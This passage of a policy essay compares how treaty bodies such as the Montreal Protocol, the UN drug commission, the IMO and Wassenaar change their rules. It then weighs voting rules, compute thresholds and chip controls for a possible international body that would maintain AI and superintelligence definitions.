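The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers. They must first seek consensus. If every effort to reach it fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment then binds every member without ratification, and members cannot opt out.

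This is an unusually strong power for governments to give one another, and they have never used it. They have adopted every adjustment by consensus.

The hardest case was probably HCFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners, in September 2007. Developing countries had until 2016 to freeze their consumption and until 2040 to end it. Several governments, including the United States, wanted earlier dates. China was the largest producer, and the developing countries wanted to know who would pay for new factories.

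The members agreed to bring the freeze forward to 2013 and the phase-out to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040. In return, they decided that the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which richer members pay into, should have stable and sufficient money to cover the agreed extra costs. The new dates became binding eight months later, in May 2008.

The double majority helps explain that bargain. China alone could not have stopped an adjustment, but the developing countries together could have. The richer countries therefore had reason to make an offer to the whole group, but not to buy off each member in turn. The last holdout, which has the strongest position under a consensus rule, has almost no leverage under the Protocol's rule.

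The binding vote covers only changes to the dates and quantities for chemicals already in the treaty. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The members had to use this process in Kigali in 2016 to add HFCs, a family of powerful greenhouse gases.

### Cannabis by two votes

Under the UN's drug conventions, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs makes scheduling decisions. The Commission has 53 members, elected by the UN's Economic and Social Council. The 1961 convention binds more than 180 countries, so most of them have no vote on a given change. The WHO's expert committee reviews the medical evidence and makes a recommendation, which the Commission can accept or reject.

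The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can change the lists under the 1961 convention, which covers heroin, cocaine and cannabis, among other substances, by a simple majority of those voting. Changes under the 1971 convention, which covers substances such as LSD and amphetamines, need two-thirds of the Commission's whole membership. The 1971 convention also lets a government decline some of the controls on a newly listed substance, though it must keep a minimum set. Under either treaty, a government that objects to a decision can ask the Economic and Social Council to review it.

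In January 2019 the WHO sent the Commission six recommendations on cannabis. One was to take the plant and its resin out of Schedule IV, which lists drugs the treaty treats as especially dangerous and of little medical value. Both would stay in Schedule I, so governments would still have to limit them to medical and scientific use.

The Commission postponed its decision twice before voting on 2 December 2020. The change passed by 27 to 25, with Ukraine abstaining. The United States, India and most of the European members voted in favor. Russia, China, Japan and Nigeria were among those against. If one government had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied and the proposal would have failed. The 27 votes in favor would also have fallen far short of the two-thirds that the 1971 convention requires.

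None of the other five recommendations passed. The one to exempt certain preparations of cannabidiol, which isn't intoxicating, lost 43 to 6. Members evidently don't always follow expert advice, even in a body whose voting rule is easy to satisfy.

The two-vote margin settled the question legally but didn't persuade the 25 countries that lost. The 1961 convention lets any country apply stricter controls than the schedules require, so they could keep their existing controls, which probably made the defeat easier to accept. If the vote had instead tightened controls on a substance they wanted to sell, they would not have had that option.

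### Silence as consent at the IMO

The IMO's older treaties were hard to update even when few members objected. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. Few governments opposed the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973, but too few completed the paperwork, and none of the amendments ever came into force.

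The treaties of the 1970s reversed the default with a procedure called tacit acceptance, which counts a member's silence as consent. Under MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, members first adopt a technical amendment by two-thirds of those voting and set a deadline for objections at least ten months away. The amendment is accepted unless, by then, at least a third of the members have objected, or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. It takes effect six months later for everyone except those who objected.

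In July 2011, China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Chile and Kuwait voted against the first mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from ships. The rules capped the carbon dioxide each new ship could emit per ton of cargo carried one nautical mile. The opponents argued that identical rules for all ships were unfair because rich countries should bear more of the burden of climate policy than poor ones. They lost by 49 votes to 5. Objections stayed far below the threshold for blocking the limits, which took effect on 1 January 2013.

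Opting out has limited benefit because members must also apply the rules to visiting ships from countries outside the agreement, so that those ships get no advantage. For example, a Brazilian shipowner who wants to unload in Rotterdam gains little from a Brazilian objection.

An IMO amendment can survive a member's objection because it is first put to a vote and then takes a high number of objections to stop. Treating silence as acceptance only keeps slow governments from holding it up. Under Wassenaar's silence procedure, a single objection still stops a text, so silence alone is not a way around a veto, though people sometimes describe tacit acceptance as one.

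Even this system can stall. In October 2025 the IMO was due to adopt a much more ambitious package, which included a charge on ships' emissions. The United States threatened the package's supporters with visa restrictions and port fees. Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year, and the motion passed by 57 to 49. It needed only a simple majority, rather than the two-thirds required to adopt the package.

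### How much does the rule explain?

We can't infer from these five bodies what would happen to Wassenaar under a different rule, because they differ in other ways too. There is no trade in Novichoks, whereas the chrysotile trade was worth about $600 million a year in the mid-2000s. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs has 53 voting members, while the Rotterdam Convention has 167 parties. The Montreal Protocol has a fund that can pay for consent. Such differences could account for much of the contrast in the table, and for much of the Australia Group's easier record.

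The Stockholm Convention, which bans or restricts long-lasting pollutants, offers a better comparison with the Rotterdam Convention. The two hold their conferences in the same building during the same two weeks, with many of the same delegates, and they have similar expert committees. But Stockholm's parties can add a chemical by a three-fourths vote when consensus fails.

| | Chemicals listed, 2023 | Chemicals listed, 2025 |
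|---|---|---|
| Stockholm (vote possible) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Rotterdam (consensus only) | 1 of 7 | 2 of 10 |

In 2025, the parties agreed to eliminate the insecticide chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention. A few days later, they failed to agree under the Rotterdam Convention that exporters should share information about it. Russia opposed the Rotterdam listing. The ban was adopted even though one would expect it to meet more resistance than a duty to share information.

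The comparison still somewhat overstates the effect of the voting rule. Rotterdam's totals include old disputes that come back at every conference. Stockholm's parties soften their bans with exemptions, including a long list for chlorpyrifos, and can decline to be bound by an individual listing. Some delegates in 2025 also thought that a Rotterdam listing for a chemical already covered by another treaty would only get in the way. I still think this comparison is the best evidence that the voting rule itself has an effect.

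Parties to the Stockholm Convention also rarely vote. In 2015, they voted 94 to 2 to list the wood preservative pentachlorophenol after India refused to agree. After that, every government knew that the others were willing to vote if a member objected.

The option of a vote can change a negotiation even if nobody uses it. If a proposal needs consensus, a government that objects can wait, because the existing text stays in force and others may offer more. If two-thirds can decide, an objector that waits may be outvoted, so it does better to ask for something specific while the others still want its agreement. Russia's behavior over the Novichoks fits this pattern, as does the 2007 bargain on HCFCs, in which developing countries got a promise of money and the others got earlier phase-out dates.

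Neither case proves that the objectors conceded because they expected to lose a vote, since negotiators don't announce such motives. The threat of a vote also works only if the majority would carry it out. Chemical weapons negotiators had reason to believe this in 2019, because in June 2018 a special conference had voted, against determined opposition, to let the OPCW identify who was behind chemical attacks.

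That vote damaged cooperation on other matters. The five-yearly review conference that November failed to agree on a final report, and the members could no longer pass the budget by consensus. On the day the members applauded the Novichok decision, Russia and China attacked the next budget, and the United States called for a roll-call vote on it. Members who lose one vote can make trouble over everything else the body does, which is a good reason to keep votes rare.

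The Rotterdam experience also suggests that members should agree on a voting rule before anyone knows whose product will be on the agenda. The parties had a lawful way to change their rule and 70 percent support for the change, but they still failed. Wassenaar's members don't have even that option, because changing the consensus rule would itself require consensus.

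## What decision rule should a body that maintains AI definitions use?

No single voting rule suits every decision such a body would face. It could let experts make routine updates by adjusting numerical limits within a range that all members had accepted in advance. Bigger changes could require the consent of the United States, China and a large majority of the other members. Only those two countries could then block a change alone, and the body would avoid adopting rules that either of them opposed and could escape by leaving. A coalition of willing countries is a poor substitute if the aim is to stop everyone from building a certain kind of AI, although its control of chip supplies would give it some leverage over outsiders.

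### What the proposals and laws provide

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The paper contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².

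The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that before training a model, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Whoever can change the limits can therefore change what the treaty bans.

A technical body proposes changes to definitions and thresholds, and a council that initially consists of the United States and China makes the final decision. Either council member can veto a change: "If consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted." In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it. The other parties may recommend amendments, but the council does not have to accept them.

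This is still a consensus rule, but two parties hold vetoes, compared with 42 in Wassenaar. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be more flexible if fewer parties must consent to changes. They also expect the council may grow, and each new member would add a veto.

The draft is unclear about whether the council must approve ordinary technical changes. One article has the technical body "propose" them, which suggests that approval is required. Another lets the technical body make the changes itself, subject to a veto, which suggests that they take effect if no one objects. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) follows the second reading. The difference matters if one of the two governments is slow or distracted.

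A different version of the treaty accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its Article XIV lets a majority of the council change technical definitions. For amendments to the main text, a third of the parties must support considering the amendment, and all parties must then accept it. If the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. MIRI's two drafts therefore give opposite answers on whether one council member can block a new threshold.

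Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks who should decide when to relax the limits. Finke assumes a cap on training computation agreed by China and NATO's members. The agreement would end after five years, and a new organization would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not accept the conditions, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. Any of the 33 countries could therefore end the limits by refusing to extend them. Finke suggests a variation that requires consent from only a chosen subset of the parties, but does not specify which parties.

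The European Union already has a working rule. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for the developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must change that number by delegated act (European Commission, *Article 51*) "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art" (full clause at ai-act-law.eu).

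The Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act, but no single member state can. The Commission's power to adopt these acts is also broader than its power over the dual-use list, because it does not depend on commitments governments have made elsewhere. The Commission can also move some boundaries without a delegated act. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it used guidelines to add a working test to the AI Act's vague definition of a general-purpose model, including a threshold of at least 10²³ training operations.

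Several newer proposals leave the rule open. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes a federal agency with an expert advisory board and a policy of seeking international agreements. Their summary includes no procedure for updating the definition of superintelligence, at home or abroad. A British bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would oblige the government to seek a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A national bill can't settle how other countries would vote, and this one is unlikely to pass. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister to back it, but that the government called it the wrong approach.

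On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety grows, so somebody would have to decide when it had grown enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes two principles for such standards but no voting procedure.

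These proposals start from different definitions. Sanders and Casar would include AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower threshold than MIRI's. Sobel's bill covers AI that could seriously damage British security by sidelining the human authorities. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes another British text that Sobel supports, which covers AI that can "escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Negotiators would have to reconcile these definitions before any body could maintain a shared one.

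### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the classic theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Suppose a group has N members and K of them must agree before it can act. Each member faces two expected costs:

- E(K), the harm from decisions that the others impose on it. This falls as K rises, and reaches zero when K equals N, because the member can then block anything.
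- D(K), the time and concessions it takes to reach a decision. This rises with K, and rises steeply near N, because each of the last few holdouts can demand a high price.

The best rule is the K that minimizes E(K) + D(K), and it depends on the subject. A group should require broader agreement for decisions that could badly hurt the people outvoted than for routine ones. Simple majority has no special status in this theory.

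By this reasoning, Wassenaar's rule is stricter than it needs to be. A new entry commits members to control an item, but each government still decides which exports to allow, so being outvoted does limited harm. The harm would be much greater under the MIRI draft, so countries with large AI projects have good reason to want a veto. A lower threshold could shut down their largest projects, and a government that continued them could face sanctions, cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centers.

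The theory also has to account for the harm of leaving an old limit in place. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer using 10²⁴ operations three years from now could match a model that takes 27 times as many today. An unchanged limit would then allow more capable models, even though nobody had voted to loosen it. Wassenaar's computer threshold becomes stricter if left unchanged, because it covers more ordinary machines as hardware improves.

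Even an uncontested Wassenaar change takes fourteen months to two and a half years to reach US law. On the same trend, developers could get 3.6 to 16 times as much out of each operation in that time.

### Forty-two chances to object

A simple calculation shows why consensus is hard to reach in a large group. Imagine that each of 42 states accepts a proposal with probability *p*, and that their choices are independent. The chance that all of them accept is *p*⁴². At 0.99 that is about 66 percent, and at 0.95 it is about 12 percent. A two-thirds vote needs only 28 acceptances:

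| Chance that each state accepts | All 42 accept | At least 28 accept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 66% | Almost certain |
| 95% | 12% | Almost certain |
| 80% | Less than 0.01% | 99% |
| 60% | Practically zero | 24% |

The two-thirds rule stops most proposals that each state is only 60 percent likely to accept, but it lets through proposals that several states oppose. If each state were 80 percent likely to accept a proposal, an average of eight or nine governments would object to each one.

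The number of vetoes matters more than the number of members. If only two states have a veto and each independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, both accept it about 90 percent of the time. The chance that all veto holders accept falls to 77 percent with five vetoes and to 18 percent with the 33 countries in Finke's scenario.

Governments negotiate before they decide, so their choices aren't independent, and sponsors rewrite or drop a text that is heading for defeat. Allies also tend to accept or reject the same things, which makes full agreement more likely than the formula implies. By the end of the autumn 2008 meeting, Wassenaar's experts had agreed on 15 of 17 American proposals. If their governments had decided independently, each would have needed to accept about 99.7 percent of the time. More plausibly, the American delegates knew what others would accept and bargained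 over the rest.

The formula also obscures the kind of conflict that arose after 2022. Suppose 41 states are certain to accept a control on quantum computers and Russia has a 10 percent chance of accepting it. The average chance of acceptance is almost 98 percent, but consensus would still fail nine times out of ten. A two-thirds vote would succeed every time. The result in such a case depends mostly on whether the likely objector has a veto.

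### What each rule would have changed in Wassenaar

| Rule | Likely effect in Wassenaar | Main difficulty in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | None, since this is the present rule | One member can freeze a limit while the technology moves on |
| Qualified majority, such as two-thirds | Members could have added quantum computers over Russia's objection | An outvoted power may ignore the limit or leave |
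| Majority that must include named powers | Probably none for the blocked items, because the founders would have named Russia | The list of powers can go out of date |
| Tacit acceptance | None if one objection stops a change; if it took a third of the members, quantum computers would probably have passed | A silent government may not be ready to comply |
| Opt-outs | Russia could have exempted itself while the others shared one entry, but only if it had no veto as well | A ban fails if a capable state exempts itself |
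| Expiry dates | Russia could have ended existing controls by refusing to renew them | One member can end the limits by waiting |
| Suspension of members | The others could have proceeded without Russia, if enough of them had voted to suspend it | A suspended state has less reason to comply |
| Expert updates within preset limits | Experts could have raised the computer threshold without waiting for a plenary; quantum computers would still have needed a decision | Experts can adjust a number but not replace a bad measure |

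By November 2025 at least 36 members had put controls on quantum computers into their own laws, eight more than a two-thirds vote would have required. Some might have voted no in 2022, when the parameters were less settled, but a vote would probably have produced a common entry by 2023. The EU could then have copied that entry without finding a new legal argument.

Giving vetoes only to certain named powers would have been of limited help to Wassenaar. The governments that founded it in 1996 wanted Russia, a major arms exporter, to join, and Russia was very unlikely to do so under a rule that gave the United States a veto but not Russia. A rule that Russia accepted would have removed 40 other members' vetoes but kept Russia's, which was the one that mattered in 2022.

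An opt-out lets an objector stay out of a change without stopping it. But Russia had little reason to be satisfied with that, because its enemies were using the lists to decide what to deny it, and exempting Russia from controlling its own quantum exports would not have changed that. An opt-out therefore helps only when it replaces the veto, because otherwise a member in Russia's position can still block the change.

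If every Wassenaar entry had carried an expiry date, as those with validity notes did, Russia could have emptied the lists after 2022 by refusing every renewal. Finke's five-year agreement has the same weakness. Finke also points out that developers who expect the limits to end could spend the final months preparing to expand, and that lobbyists can time their efforts to the expiry date.

Suspension is meant for a member whose conflict with the others goes beyond any one item. The others would need the power to suspend it without its vote, and members would have to agree in advance on what justifies suspension. A vote to suspend Russia from Wassenaar might have driven other members away, as might an attempt to expel it. Suspension could also backfire in an AI agreement, because a country that is already breaking the rules is the one the members most need to restrain.

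### The case for consensus

The great advantage of consensus is that governments usually carry out what they have accepted, and an international body has few ways to make a powerful country carry out anything else. If Wassenaar's rules had allowed majority votes, the other members could have outvoted Russia on quantum computers, but the control would have applied to Russian exports only if Russia wrote it into its own law. A vote would still have been worthwhile, because the other members wanted a common text for themselves more than they wanted Russia to control its exports.

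An AI limit has much less value if the United States or China refuses to follow it, and either country could leave the agreement that sets it. Finke lists precedents in arms control, including the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many governments don't recognize North Korea's withdrawal.

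The MIRI draft is meant to make leaving difficult. A country must give twelve months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so after losing a vote. Finke proposes only four months' notice, because an outsider that obtained enough chips could build a large data center in about that time, and the members would need to be able to respond.

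This argument justifies a veto only for countries whose departure would wreck the agreement. If a country with no advanced AI industry left over a disputed threshold, the others could carry on, yet Wassenaar's rule gives such a country the same veto as the United States. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that requiring several approvers to agree also protects against abuse. They study chips with a built-in processor that would enforce agreed rules, so whoever controlled the updates could control other countries' computers. As an alternative, they discuss requiring a large majority, which could also guard against abuse.

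Requiring consensus for every decision can let a country block an investigation of itself. In the MIRI draft, both council members, the United States and China, must approve any short-notice inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft does let each of the two powers run its own verification and station inspectors at large training sites. But even up-to-date definitions may make little difference if the body that maintains them needs a suspect's permission to investigate.

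### Consent to a range instead of a number

A body can keep much of the benefit of consensus without requiring it for every change. All members would agree at the start on a technical annex, the part of an agreement that holds definitions and thresholds, and on how far experts may change each number. A change within that range would take effect unless, say, two-thirds of the members voted to stop it. Every government would already have accepted the limits on what the experts could change, although it would not control when they made changes.

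*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report on the same kind of chips, similarly suggests requiring a supermajority to update the whole system but a smaller majority to change a parameter within a specified range. It also notes that an update could change how the system accepts future updates. Members should not give the experts that power, because the experts could use it to get around the range.

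Suppose the members start from MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations and let experts divide it by up to three each year, to match the trend in efficiency. The limit could fall to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, 3.7 × 10²² after three, and 10²² after a little more than four. That last figure is the level at which monitoring begins in the current draft, so the experts' range would need a floor, and the members would have to negotiate again before the limit reached it.

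This procedure would have handled the Wassenaar computer threshold well if the range had been wide enough for the threshold to rise from 29 to 70. It would have been less useful for the first American chip test. Experts could have lowered the limit on connection speed, but Nvidia could have slowed its chips' connections again. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to replace the measure itself. An AI body could face the same problem if developers made models much more capable without more training, for example by giving them more computation when they answer questions.

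Choosing a number within a range is also partly political. Changing the number by a factor of three can determine which companies may train their next model, so governments will lobby the experts or try to appoint friendly ones. If the body published how it calculated each change and why, this influence would be harder to hide, but governments would still try to exert it.

The body could require two-thirds of all members, including both the United States and China, to approve new measures, changes beyond the range and any loosening of the main limits. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a study of how alliances decide whether to retaliate, shows how to write such rules in a single form. Each state has a weight, and a proposal passes if the weights of the states in favor add up to more than a threshold. In a body of 42, the United States and China could each have a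 weight of 100 and every other member a weight of 1, with a threshold of 225. A proposal would then need both powers and at least 26 other members. Without one of the two powers, its total could reach only 140.

This list of powers with a veto could become outdated. Giving a veto to any member that holds more than a certain share of the world's AI chips might be fairer, but it would reward countries for buying chips. A fixed list is cruder but doesn't create that incentive. The members could review the list at a set date, though neither power would be likely to give up its veto.

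The two vetoes also mean that either power could keep the other under an outdated limit indefinitely. But if the danger is real, letting the limits lapse when the two disagree is worse, because either country could end them by refusing to negotiate. If the existing limit stays in force by default and countries may withdraw after long notice, a country that wants to leave at least has to announce it. Governments that consider the danger exaggerated will prefer that the limits lapse by default, and the two sides would have to settle that disagreement before they could agree on any rule.

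### When a coalition is not enough

If an AI body deadlocked, some of its members could adopt matching national rules, as the allies did with quantum computers. CSIS reports that some experts favor small regimes modeled on the G7 that include key technology suppliers, such as South Korea and the Netherlands, because small groups decide faster.

That works for export controls if the coalition controls something scarce, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands do with chipmaking equipment. Such controls have an effect even when a few suppliers stay outside the coalition, because a buyer who can get only part of what it needs is worse off.

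A ban on building superintelligence cannot partly succeed in this way. If the danger is as great as the ban's supporters believe, one project anywhere would be enough to cause disaster. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expected that if both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up with today's best models, probably within a couple of years.

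A better voting rule can reduce the number of countries that must agree to a definition, but every country capable of building the banned system must still comply with it. Like consensus, full compliance becomes less likely as the number of countries grows. Suppose five countries could build the system and each has a 95 percent chance of complying for the life of the agreement. If their choices are independent, there is a 77 percent chance that all five comply. With ten capable countries, the chance falls to 60 percent.

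Even if a country rejects the definition, controlling chips can stop it from building the AI systems the definition covers, because it needs chips to build them and so few companies make chips. MIRI's draft agreement would let only its parties own large chip clusters, and would track every new chip from the factory.

How well this works depends on how much computation a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, about 8,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. They would cost about $250 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, and a coalition would have a reasonable chance of noticing a purchase that large. Reaching the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a year would take only 80 H100s, or ten standard servers, at a cost of about $2.5 million. CSIS writes that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls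 and that nearly 150 have weak oversight. Smugglers could probably move ten servers through some of the countries with weak oversight.

The advantage also shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If the efficiency trend continued for three years, about 300 H100s could do the work that now takes 8,000. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as the supply of chips. But a coalition cannot stop that research in countries that have not joined, and software is much easier to copy than a lithography machine.

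China is the hardest case. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the proposed limit, on chips it already had. China can also make fairly advanced chips itself. Withholding new chips could slow China's largest projects, but a coalition without China could not use chip supply to enforce a limit near 10²⁴.

A coalition that included both the United States and China would be in a much better position. The remaining countries would depend on it for nearly all advanced chips, and the two powers could add sanctions or offer supervised access to AI as a reward for joining. Chip supply can therefore help the two powers bring in everyone else once they agree, but it can't replace an agreement between them.

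It also depends on Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. China claims the island and would object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections and declare itself bound by the agreement, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then have to follow every change in the definitions without a vote on any of them.
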